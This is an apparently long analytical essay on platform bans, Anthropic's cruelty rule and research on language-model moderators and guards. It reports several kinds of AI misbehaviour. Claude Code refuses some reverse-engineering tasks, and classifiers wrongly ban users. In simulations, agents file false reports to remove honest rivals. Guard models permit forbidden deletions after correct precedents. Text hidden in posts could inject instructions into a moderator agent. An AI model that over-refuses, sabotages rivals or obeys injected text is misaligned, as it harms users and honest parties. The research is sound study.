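Even an accurate overall rate could mislead honest users. Suppose bulk operators owned 10.4 million of the banned accounts and ordinary individuals owned the other million. If all 42,000 reversals corrected mistakes about individuals, at least 4.2% of the bans on individuals were wrong, more than ten times the overall rate. Banning another ten million fake accounts would lower the overall rate without making the bans on individuals more accurate. Neither rate is an honest user's chance of losing an account, which also depends on how many honest users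 there are.

The Chinese technology site 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) treats the same one-in-ten figure as proof that appeals are nearly useless, but reviewers would also reject most appeals if most of the people appealing had broken the rules. A rate below the platforms' 30% in the EU doesn't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate either, since its reviewers may be stricter about granting appeals.

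The rise from 3% to 11% is just as ambiguous, because worse detection and more careful review would both produce it. Anthropic could find out which explanation is right with a blind recheck of a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed. If it published the results by type of offense, outsiders would also learn whether the mistakes mostly involved fake accounts or conduct.

### The researcher and the television

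On 23 October 2026, OpenAI told a security researcher who posts as log4j that it had deactivated the researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse". log4j also lost about $500 in credit, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). Two days earlier, log4j had published a write-up of reverse engineering a 2025 Samsung television, or working out how its software operates from the finished product. The researcher denied ever using OpenAI's services to hunt for flaws maliciously or to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw.

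A television's software comes as machine code, which a model can help turn into code a person can read. The owner might then remove advertising that tracks viewers. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) describes people doing this and others reviving devices that manufacturers had abandoned. An attacker looking for a way into other people's televisions would start with the same steps. OpenAI cannot tell from the code and the questions who owns the television or what the user will do next.

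OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as modifying code, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context. A detector that flags reverse engineering is therefore using it as a proxy for abuse, and it wrongly flags people who repair or study their own devices.

Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that such blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, its coding tool, and was fixing the problem. On 3 November log4j posted an email in which OpenAI apologized, said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored access. The email did not mention reverse engineering or a policy change. Gogineni's post is therefore the clearest public statement of where OpenAI draws the line, but in it he does not explain what would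 turn permitted reverse engineering into abuse.

Koebler suspects a commercial motive, arguing that AI companies are protecting other big corporations from customers who want control of their own devices. If he is right, "cyber abuse" was a pretext. The evidence in log4j's case points the other way, since OpenAI reversed the ban and one of its engineers publicly denied that any prohibition existed. But both happened after a public outcry, so they are weak evidence of what happens to little-known users. Koebler reports that other people had received warnings or restrictions after similar work.

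His argument fits Anthropic somewhat better. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has refused some reverse-engineering tasks, and 新智元 reports that the company has confirmed a restriction on cloning games. That restriction protects other companies, though Anthropic has not hidden it. A refusal also does less damage than a ban, because the user can keep using the account for other work.

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes getting the same label after pasting in the résumés of candidates for security jobs. Nobody has verified the story, but the mechanism is plausible. People who test defenses use attack terms in their résumés to describe their work, just as Danny Mekić needed a word for abuse material to discuss a law against it.

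OpenAI also suspended accounts by mistake in June 2026. *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users* attributes the suspensions to a software bug, although some users first took them as punishment for discussing OpenAI's competitors. A bug seems much more likely, because a company that wanted to punish such talk would have little reason to restore the accounts. The users' suspicion is still understandable. If a third of users had mentioned a competitor that week, a random bug would hit thousands of people who had just done so, and without a reason from the company, each of them might see a connection.

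### Notice, reasons and appeals at OpenAI and Anthropic

Users complain that neither company tells them what they did wrong. The evidence on Anthropic comes mainly from users' own reports in 新智元, which is openly hostile to the company. One developer reported losing a paid account on 3 October without warning. Anthropic rejected the appeal with a general reference to its usage policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
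|---|---|---|
| Reason given | A category, such as "Cyber Abuse" | In the developer's case, a breach of the usage policy, with no clause named |
| Appeal | A form for requesting review; the recruiter reports a standard refusal that ruled out further appeals | A form; the developer appealed again and heard that the decision was final |
| Published information | Reports on selected operations that it has disrupted | Half-yearly totals of bans, appeals and reversals, with no breakdown by reason |

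OpenAI's label is more useful to the person affected. Because log4j knew the charge was cyber abuse, other researchers could see what was at stake and object. Anthropic's totals are more useful to outsiders, despite their gaps.

A vague notice also makes it hard to prepare an appeal, because each kind of offense calls for different evidence. Someone whom the company has placed in the wrong country can send proof of address, and a researcher can show a receipt for the television. Another user in 新智元's article reports losing an account 15 minutes after opening it, without having sent a message. If that is true, the company must have reacted to something about the registration, such as the location or payment card, rather than to the user's opinions, and a notice naming the signal would have shown which it was.

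European law may not help banned users much. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both automated detection and reports from users. Anthropic regards only certain features of Claude.ai as covered by the act, so it is unclear whether a developer who lost an account over coding work could rely on the duty to give reasons, which X broke in Mekić's case.

### The rule against cruelty to Claude

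Anthropic's updated policy, announced on 8 October and effective from 12 November 2026, forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company as limiting this to "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration (such as swearing at Claude over a broken program), pushback, dark themes in fiction, and testing or research are exempt.

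Anthropic calls Claude's ability to end a conversation the "primary enforcement mechanism", according to SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026). The announcement does not mention account bans for cruelty, but the general policy still permits such a ban because it allows suspension or termination for any suspected breach.

Anthropic first gave two models the ability to end conversations in August 2025, as part of its work on whether AI systems have welfare that matters morally. It said it was "highly uncertain" about the models' moral status and wanted to take easy precautions in case they could be harmed. It also cited tests in which Claude Opus 4 showed apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could. Those tests are weak evidence of feelings, since a model trained on human writing might behave the same way without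 feeling anything.

The rule can be justified without strong evidence, however. If *p* is the probability that sustained abuse harms the model, *H* is the size of that harm and *C* is the harm the rule does to users, the precaution is worthwhile when *pH* > *C*. Ending one pointless conversation does very little harm, so even a small *p* might be enough. Banning an account can deprive a person of months of work, and a mistaken ban does this to someone who was not being cruel. The argument is therefore much stronger for ending conversations than for banning accounts. SmarterArticles adds two other possible beneficiaries: the user, who may be rehearsing a bad habit, and the people that user will talk to later. Anthropic's stated reasons for the conversation-ending feature concern the model.

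Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects the whole approach. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), published before Anthropic announced the rule, he argues that AI systems do not feel or suffer. He objects to Anthropic training Claude on a constitution that describes the model's moral status as uncertain. He thinks a powerful model trained this way will act as if it is entitled to protection, and people may then be unable to control it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* quotes him calling the protection of model welfare "very dangerous" and saying Microsoft will not do it "while I'm around".

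Suleyman is more certain about consciousness than his evidence justifies, because the fact that biological consciousness is the only kind we know about does not show that no other kind can exist. His argument about control is stronger, but it concerns what a company tells a model in training, and a company could forbid users to be cruel without mentioning this to the model. Anthropic has not kept its rules for users separate from what it tells the model, because its constitution lists the ability to end conversations among the steps it has taken partly for Claude's wellbeing. Researchers could test Suleyman's prediction by training otherwise identical models with and without such passages and comparing how readily they accept correction and shutdown.

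### Whether openness prevents drift

The cruelty rule restricts what people may say to software, on moral grounds that many of them reject. Anthropic published the rule's wording and exceptions five weeks before it took effect, so people could learn the rule without inferring it from unexplained bans, Suleyman could attack it by name, and users who disliked it could leave. People can't do any of this when a company disguises a value rule as spam control.

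A published rule can still be applied in different ways. "Needless" and "no discernible purpose" leave a lot to the enforcer's judgment, as "reputational risk" did at banks. Here the usual enforcer is Claude, which the rule also protects. If a new version of Claude ends conversations more readily, the rule becomes stricter without any change to the policy's text. Claude might then end a conversation with a novelist who writes a cruel scene without saying that it is fiction.

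Anthropic has already expanded the rule's scope, though openly. The feature began with two models in its consumer apps and has since been added to Claude Code. The policy now covers everyone who submits text to Anthropic's products, including developers who build on them. But Anthropic's dated announcements, like Meta's change log, record only changes in wording.

A matched-pair test could detect some changes in Claude's judgment. A tester would send Claude the same series of insults in two conversations, saying in one that models may be conscious and in the other that they are only machines. If Claude repeatedly ended only the second conversation, it would be penalizing an opinion about AI as well as abuse. The exemption for testing appears to allow this, and a tester could easily run hundreds of pairs. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether Claude's treatment of the two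 opinions had changed.

Outsiders would also need to know how many conversations Claude ended and how many accounts Anthropic penalized under this clause. None of the 11.4 million bans resulted from it, because they came before it took effect. The first total that could include such bans will cover July to December 2026, and outsiders won't be able to identify them unless Anthropic starts to break its figures down by reason.

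## How language models perform as judges of rules

Anthropic mainly lets Claude decide when a user's cruelty should end a conversation, and language models reportedly handle about half of Meta's review requests. In practice, the model's interpretation then determines what a rule means. Experiments published in 2026 show that language models respond to a policy's content, but their verdicts also shift with its layout, the other items in the prompt and their own earlier decisions. They also often keep applying the idea of harm they learned in training. People are inconsistent judges too, and tend to widen a category when examples of it become rare.

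### How people widen a category as it becomes rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested this in seven experiments. In the first, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some of the students. By the end, these students were calling some dots blue that they would not have at the start. Students who saw a steady mix judged the dots the same way throughout.

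The effect appeared even when the researchers told people that blue dots would "definitely decrease", instructed them to be consistent, or paid them to be consistent. It also appeared when the decrease was sudden. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

More serious judgments shifted in the same way. As threatening faces became rare in a series of 800 computer-generated faces, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the last experiment, people acted as members of a research ethics board and judged 240 proposed studies. Once unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. This task comes closest to enforcing a rule, but the participants were applying a broad notion of ethics. A moderator with a detailed rulebook might be more consistent.

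A likely explanation is that people judge each case partly by comparing it with others they have seen. But rarity does not always have this effect. Research on visual search usually finds the opposite, with people missing more targets when targets are rare (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, found that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn after each decision if they were right. Moderators seldom get such prompt feedback, and only a study of moderators at work could show which way their judgments shift.

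### What this predicts for an enforcer that succeeds

If moderators do behave like Levari's participants, they will apply a rule more broadly as they succeed in reducing violations. Suppose that each day 200 posts break a rule against harassment and another 100 are rude but allowed. The moderators remove all 200 violations and, by mistake, 20 of the rude posts. Their work drives most harassers away, and a year later only 20 posts a day break the rule, while 100 are still rude but allowed.

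| | At the start | A year later, same standard | A year later, wider standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Rude but allowed posts removed | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 9% | 50% | 75% |

Even if nobody's standard changes, half of the removals are now wrong because violations have become rarer. A wider standard raises that share to three-quarters. It also makes the drop in harassment harder to see, since violations have fallen by 90% but removals by only 64%. A manager who watches the number of removals may conclude that harassment is still common and ask for stricter enforcement. By then the rule against harassment has largely become a rule about manners, which will most affect communities that speak bluntly.

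No published experiment appears to have repeated Levari's test on a language model. The nearest substitute is in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, where Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network that processes inputs in order and keeps some memory of earlier ones. It classified numbers instead of text and had only one hidden unit, which makes it a poor guide to modern language models. After training on a sequence in which one category became rare, it erred in the opposite direction from Levari's participants, missing 39% of the rare category and almost none of the common one. Models that learn by minimizing their errors tend to do this because the common category is usually the safer guess.

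A language model that receives one post per prompt, with no record of earlier posts, cannot detect that violations have become rare. The mix of posts could still affect it if a company put many posts in one prompt, or retrained it on recent decisions by people whose definition of a violation had widened. Researchers could test this directly by mixing the same 100 borderline posts into two streams, one with 50% violations and the other with 5%, and counting how many of the 100 the model flags in each. They could run each stream twice, once with a fresh prompt for every post and once as a long conversation, to see whether the surrounding posts caused any difference.

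### Verdicts that depend on the rest of the batch

Companies often put many items in one prompt to save money, and there is good evidence that the surrounding items affect how a model judges each one. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five fairly small models rate 2,000 social media comments for harm in random batches of 25, then shuffled the comments into new batches. Between 13% and 16% of the decisions changed, though the comments and instructions were the same. Trivial changes, such as renaming the comments' labels, altered only 4% to 7%. Four larger models changed 8% to 15% of their decisions in new batches.

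The models' overall accuracy barely changed, because new mistakes roughly offset those that disappeared. A company that checked only accuracy would miss the problem, but a user whose comment was in the wrong batch would still lose the comment. Taking a majority vote over nine different orders of the same batch removed less than half of the changes. Xie and Alanwar recommend giving ambiguous items their own prompt.

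Their batches were random, so they do not show what happens as violations become rare. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) comes closer, describing an earlier test in which a language model rated the relevance of the same moderately relevant documents after either highly relevant or irrelevant ones. Xie and Alanwar report that it found contrast effects, meaning that a middling document seems less relevant after good ones and more relevant after bad ones. It is unknown whether harm works like relevance, but if it does, a borderline post will look worse among harmless posts, just as a purple dot looked bluer among purple dots.

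A model's own past answers can also sway it. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on questions about forum comments, computer code and meals, asked either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. For forum comments, a model's most frequent answer after the earlier questions differed from its answer to the same question asked alone in about 11% of cases. Five earlier answers had as much effect as 50, and the effect was about twice as large on items the model was unsure about. The direction of the shift is unclear because Temkit's scoring formula and written conclusions contradict each other on it.

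### What happens when someone rewords the policy

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) kept the cases fixed and changed the policy. The cases were 500 records of AI agents' actions, which the judges had to label safe or unsafe. Four of the judges were small models of the kind companies use for cheap automated checks. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 cases and the others judged 200 to 300. The paper also tested a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

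One test replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". Verdicts should change here, and they did in 32% to 71% of cases. Nearly all the changes were from unsafe to safe, as the new wording required.

In another test, the researchers only moved the policy's exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. Three people checked that such rewrites kept the policy's meaning, so no verdict should have changed. Some verdicts change even when a model receives the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted this noise.

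| Judge | Changed when the policy became lenient | Changed when exceptions moved, beyond noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | none | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 6.4% | 0.7% |

For every judge, the lenient policy changed at least five times as many verdicts as the moved exceptions did. These figures do not support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". The larger model's result suggests that better models may not have this fault, though one model is not enough to establish a trend.

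For the cheaper judges, the fault is still big enough to matter. Suppose a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5 reviews a million cases a year for a company. If the company reorganizes its rules page and logs the change as an edit for clarity, about 64,000 verdicts could change. The number might be lower in ordinary traffic, because half the cases in the main collection were deliberately ambiguous, but the researchers found that rewrites also changed verdicts on clear cases.

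Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mainly from safe to unsafe. Some of these changes may be noise. But if a model takes official-looking details as a sign of strictness, it could apply a rule more broadly after each committee review, even if the committee leaves the rule unchanged.

### Judges that keep their own definition of harm

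A judge can also fail by changing its verdicts too little when a rule's definitions change. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on user requests using unusual definitions of safety. One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made it unsafe even to ask where to find help with self-harm. On a set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions, but they changed only about 5%.

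The judges were also about as accurate with no definition as with the researchers' standard one, apparently because they had already learned something close to it in training. The researchers call this learned definition a prior, meaning one the model has before it receives the instructions.

A control test supports this explanation. It kept the definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", and removed every mention of safety. The judges then followed the unusual definitions more than twice as well. They had evidently understood the definitions before, but the word "unsafe" had led them to apply the meaning they learned in training.

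Weng and colleagues, by contrast, found that a lenient policy changed up to 71% of verdicts, but the two studies asked for different things. Moving from strict to lenient asks the judge to accept more risk without changing what it considers risky, whereas declaring all talk of self-harm safe contradicts what it considers risky. Weng and colleagues also used many cases on which people's strict and lenient labels differ, so more verdicts could change. Together, the studies suggest that a company can fairly easily make a judge stricter or more lenient, but has trouble changing what the judge considers harmful.

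A model judge can therefore end up enforcing someone else's broader rule in place of a narrow local one. For example, a support forum might let people speak frankly about having harmed themselves and forbid only encouraging others to do so. A judge with a strong prior against such posts may remove them anyway. The forum's owners would then be enforcing the norms of the company that trained the model while believing they were enforcing their own rule. Users who compared the removals with the published rule might suspect that it was a pretext, though nobody intended it as one.

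The same rigidity has advantages. A judge with a fixed concept of harm is less likely to broaden it as violations become rare. It may also keep classifying peaceful criticism as safe when an owner redefines it as "unsafe". Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that developers may deliberately make safety judges hard to redirect, and warn that more adaptable judges would be more vulnerable to false information. Replacing the labels with numbers would make a judge follow both good and bad rules more closely.

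### When a correct decision leads to a wrong one

Human judges use precedents to treat like cases alike, but language models can copy a precedent without checking whether the cases are alike. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, tested 13 openly available models as guards that decide whether to carry out requests such as deleting a file. In one task, the guard had to keep files under a legal hold, an order to preserve them as possible evidence.

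Each guard worked through a queue of ten items. The third item was either an ordinary file or one whose legal hold had been lifted, and deleting it was correct either way. The seventh was a file still on hold. A guard that judged each file separately would treat the seventh the same way whichever file came third.

The most affected guard, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, handled the seventh item safely 94.5% of the time after an ordinary item, but 47.1% of the time after the similar one. The drop was 22.9 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and about one point or less for the two most resistant models. These figures come from the settings with the largest effect for each model.

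When the researchers edited the history so that the guard appeared to have skipped the earlier item, it became more likely to skip the later one too. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested this way. When asked for a one-word verdict before acting, most guards wrote that the forbidden action was allowed. An auditor searching the log for the first mistake would find only correct decisions before the violation.

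The main experiments measured wrongful permission, not wrongful punishment, but the mechanism suggests that models could make both errors. After correctly banning a spammer who posted one link 200 times, a model might ban the next account that does the same, even if it belongs to a charity with permission to do so, because the model would now be treating repetition, rather than spam, as the violation. This is a prediction that Tian and colleagues' method could test if the researchers swapped the roles of the permitted and forbidden items. They have also shown that the fault can be corrected with further training on paired examples, which restored nearly perfect safety in every model they retrained.

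### Rules, purposes and unwritten exceptions

Even so, language models may understand rules. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) compares models with people on cases where a rule's text and purpose conflict. For example, a restaurant might ban dogs to keep noisy pets from disturbing customers. A well-trained guide dog breaks the text of this rule but not its purpose, and a noisy pet monkey does the reverse.

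Both a rule's text and its purpose influenced the models' answers, as they did people's. The pattern held for new cases that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended, so the models were not just repeating published answers. On the new cases, people gave slightly less weight to the text than they had on the old ones, and so did every model in that experiment.

Considering a rule's purpose is an important skill, because an enforcer who ignores it will throw out a guide dog under a rule against dogs. But purpose can widen a rule as well as narrow it. A judge that uses the same rule to ban a monkey is enforcing something nobody wrote down. The stated aim of Meta's spam rule is now to protect users from content meant to "overwhelm" them, and a model that reasons from that purpose could apply the rule to a burst of sincere political posts.

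Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, describe this gap using legal theory's distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule because it settles most cases in advance, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because it leaves the decision to whoever applies it. They argue that Facebook's hate speech policy became more rule-like, at least until 2025, while enforcement by language models works more like a standard. In effect, the model creates vast numbers of tiny, context-specific rules that users can't read, unlike the published ones.

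This argument is persuasive about transparency but less so as a complaint about automation in particular, since human moderators also make unwritten distinctions. Outsiders with access to a model can at least map its distinctions by submitting thousands of test cases, which would be impractical with a human moderator.

### Audits by topic, viewpoint and identity

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how models from OpenAI and DeepSeek treated Wikipedia articles on contested subjects. Refusal rates changed over time for four of the five systems. During one period, refusals reached 60% for articles on the topic "Israel Global Image". In another period, GPT-4.1 refused 30% of the material on abortion. GPT-5 flagged the articles "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", citing medical instructions and "potentially dangerous procedural details".

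OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less than GPT-4.1 but had not documented the changes by topic. Users could therefore have faced a different rule on abortion from one week to the next without notice. The refusal percentages may look more dramatic than they are, because two refusals make 20% if a topic has only ten articles.

These differences are between topics, so they do not show that a model prefers one side of a dispute. When a model refuses to handle an encyclopedia article on the history of abortion, people on both sides lose a useful source. Detecting viewpoint bias would take a matched-pair test, which is easier to run on a language model than on a social network because the tester can send it text without creating accounts. But the result depends on the prompt, the policy and the batch, and outsiders rarely know which ones a platform uses.

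In an earlier sample of 2,000 comments, Xie and Alanwar looked separately at those that target a race. Gemma-4 flagged 58% of them when it rated each comment alone and 35% when it rated them in batches, while GLM-4 flagged more of them in batches. A platform that switched to batches to save money could therefore weaken or strengthen its protection against racist abuse without intending to. The experiment does not show whether these changes were larger than those for other comments.

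*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds that language models from 2026 hardly ever favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, which used to be the best-known bias of language models as judges. Sentiment and authority still sway them. If the same is true in moderation, a model might judge an angry complaint differently from a calm one with the same content, or a post that cites an official source differently from one that relies on personal experience.

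Misreading slang is a common reason for penalizing a community unfairly, but it may be easier to fix. Alloula and colleagues gave their judges short explanations of new expressions and events in 194 English requests. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by about 10%, and judges mostly ignored irrelevant explanations. A platform could therefore add a glossary of a community's terms to the prompt, although at least one model did slightly worse with the extra information. The glossary would also help only with words the model does not know. If the model has already learned to read a term as hostile, it may still do so despite the glossary.

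### Algorithmic flags on Wikipedia

Older research suggests that automation can make moderation fairer. Wikipedia's volunteer moderators often treated the lack of an account or a profile page as a warning sign, so they could watch newcomers and anonymous editors too closely while overlooking damage by established ones. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied a tool that highlighted edits when a model's estimated risk of damage passed a threshold.

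Edits just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in how often moderators undo them must come mostly from the flag. Moderators undid flagged edits more often, and the increase was especially large for edits by established editors. The flags thus made moderators rely less on who had written an edit. Flagging also made it less likely that someone would later reverse the moderator's decision, which could mean that the decisions were better or that other editors deferred to the flag.

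Flags based on an edit's content can direct moderators to damage by both newcomers and established editors. Suppose newcomers make 1,000 edits a day, of which 4% are damaging, and established editors make 9,000, of which 1% are damaging. A newcomer's edit is four times as likely to be damaging, but established editors account for 90 of the 130 damaging edits. Moderators who check only newcomers will miss all 90. But if the model behind the flags counts inexperience as a sign of damage, it will send moderators back to the newcomers.

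The gain in fairness came mainly from greater strictness toward established editors rather than leniency toward newcomers. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker described the link between flagging and fairness as complex and dependent on context. The gain also depended on a division of labor that some platforms have since abandoned. On Wikipedia, software flagged edits and a person decided what to do about them, so each could catch some of what the other missed. When a language model both finds the violation and decides the case, as increasingly happens at Meta, no moderator is there to correct it.

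### When automation reduces bias and when it fixes it in place

Automation is most likely to reduce bias when it flags conduct that people have been ignoring and those people are free to disagree with it. It entrenches bias when a model trained on biased decisions then decides every case itself. The Dutch childcare model, which was trained on officials' past findings, carried that risk before language models were used for such work.

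Uniformity adds to the problem. Nunes and colleagues found that two of the four models in their first experiment gave much less varied answers than people did, even after the researchers adjusted the models' settings to increase variety. If 30 of 100 moderators consider a community's slang abusive, a post that uses it has a 70% chance of staying up. If a platform replaces all 100 with one model that classifies the slang as the 30 did, the model will remove every such post, which is much worse for that community. A model that classified it as the other 70 did would be better for the community, and either model would be more consistent than the moderators were.

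Companies can at least detect when a rule drifts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that keeps dated versions of its policies and prompts, and uses fixed versions of its models where possible. Its operators test each model update on a gold set, a collection of cases with agreed answers, and periodically relabel older samples so that figures from different years stay comparable. These checks would expose the widening that Levari found, because a judge whose standard had changed would judge the same cases differently.

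But a gold set reflects the judgment of the people who labeled it. If they mistook a community's slang for abuse, a model that repeats their mistake will score higher than one that reads the slang correctly. Members of the affected communities would also need to label some of the cases, without seeing the existing labels. Where they disagree with the gold set, the company has to decide whose reading of the rule to enforce, and it should publish that choice as part of the rule.

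## AI agents that report, block and remove other agents

Some AI agents can act on their judgments by hiding an account, reporting a competitor or refusing another agent's request. The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, said his own agent deleted spam and hid abusive accounts there. In simulations published later that year, badly behaved agents used a reporting system to get rid of rivals, and a dishonest host used one against innocent agents. Some writers on the long-term future want to give a superhuman AI far more power but limit its role mostly to keeping the peace.

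### Moltbook and its moderator

Moltbook works like Reddit, but its members are AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person. Many of them use OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on the owner's computer (Fortune, 2026). Owners typically give their agent a simple personality and tell it to join. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built the site with his own OpenClaw agent, which he named Clawd Clawderberg in tribute to Meta's chief executive. Five days after he started, Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million members.

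The main evidence that this agent moderated the site is Schlicht's own statement. Platformer describes the agent as a builder and does not mention moderation. It is unclear what the agent counted as abuse, whether the owners of hidden accounts got a notice, and whether Schlicht reviewed its decisions. The agent may have been enforcing system-health rules, value rules or both.

More is known about the rules for ordinary members. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) analyzed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days between January and March 2026. Every half hour, a member agent was supposed to download a checklist from Moltbook and follow it. During those weeks, Moltbook added a separate rules file that limited how often agents could post and what new agents could do. Archived copies show six changes to the instructions. Hard limits, such as a cap on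 posting or a content filter, changed the agents' behavior at once. Agents ignored softer advice, such as staying on topic, until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. Schlicht's moderator ran on the same software, so what it hid probably also depended on the exact wording of its instructions, as the verdicts of language-model judges do.

Moltbook marked about 132,000 posts (10%) and about 72,000 comments (1%) as spam. The labels don't show whether Schlicht's agent or ordinary code applied them, or how many were wrong. The filtering also missed leaked login credentials and discussions of how to attack computer systems, which Zerhoudi and colleagues found still on the site.

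Some of the usual signs of abuse make no sense on a site for AI agents. Fast bursts of activity, which Meta blamed for the No Kings suspension, are normal there. Among Moltbook's 100 most active persistent agents, a quarter of all actions came less than a second after the same agent's previous one. Platformer points out that Moltbook also reverses the usual rule about fake accounts, because it tries to keep humans out. A fake account there belongs to a person posing as a bot. Even a simple system-health rule therefore depends on a decision about who the service is for.

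Moltbook's members could also have enforced norms by voting, but they cast only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. They objected more often in words, although complaints do not remove posts. *MoltNet* (2026) examined how communities reacted to a wave of posts containing commands for a token protocol. Of 60 communities that discussed the wave although it had not reached them, half complained about it.

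A moderator like Schlicht's is also vulnerable to the accounts it polices. Anyone can hide instructions to an OpenClaw agent in ordinary-looking text, and a moderator has to read what members post, so a spammer could try to trick the moderator into hiding a competitor's account. The security company Wiz found 1.5 million of Moltbook's access tokens exposed, which could have let outsiders post as other people's agents. A moderator that hid a hijacked account would have punished the victim of a break-in, as Meta did with JuneteenthNY.

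It is unclear how long Schlicht's agent kept the job. When the data ended on 9 March, 93% of the agents that had taken at least five actions had been silent for more than two days. On a site that empties this fast, a moderator can appear to have reduced abuse when the abusers have left on their own.

### What happens when any report removes its target

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what agents do when they can report one another. They built three simulated settings:

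- Marketing agents post about products, and simulated users vote for the posts they like.
- Chatbots answer the same request in pairs, and users choose the better answer.
- Fishing companies share a lake, where overfishing can wipe out the stock for everyone.

The agents had to follow written rules adapted from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's policies and a United Nations code on responsible fishing. Half of the agents were good and half were bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They told other bad agents to win at all costs, and in some versions they also hinted that these agents should abuse the reporting system or directly told them to. A separate language model judged which agents had actually broken the rules. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every combination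 eight times.

In the first version, any report removed its target immediately. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the bad agents that had received only the unrelated training filed many false reports against rivals. The system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told the agents filing false reports to do so, but some reasoned explicitly that a report could eliminate a competitor.

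In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent mostly reported real violations, probably because overfishing hurts everyone and so even a selfish agent has a reason to report those who do it. In the other two settings, every rival takes votes, so removing an honest one helps as much as removing a cheat. Agents told to win at all costs did not distinguish violators from honest rivals, and their false reports eliminated most of the fishing companies within three rounds. People who report political email they dislike as spam create a similar problem, since a report can serve the reporter's interests without being evidence that anyone broke a rule.

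The count of false reports is somewhat too high. The researchers' judge agreed with a more expensive one on 81% to 89% of agents but tended to miss violations, so it must have classed some true reports as false. However, it also assessed the good agents' reports and classed a much smaller share of those as false.

### Weighing a report by the reporter's record

Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check each report before removing anyone. This helped in all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, but an agent that made a false report still faced no penalty and could try again in the next round. They also tried removing any agent whose report the checker rejected. This rule punishes an honest mistake as harshly as sabotage, and in one combination it did worse than removing agents at random.

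The most dependable method gave each agent a reliability score. In its simple form, an agent with *v* accepted and *f* rejected reports has the score

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When agents report the same target, the system adds up their scores and runs a check only once the sum reaches 2/3, so a new agent can trigger a check alone, but an agent with a poor record needs others to report the same target.

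The weakness of this version is that an agent can earn credit with true reports and spend it on false ones. The improved version makes each rejected report cost more than the last. It replaces *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), where *k* sets how severe the penalty is. With *k* = 3, the scores work out as follows:

| Accepted reports | Rejected reports | Simple score | Score with escalating penalties |
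|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
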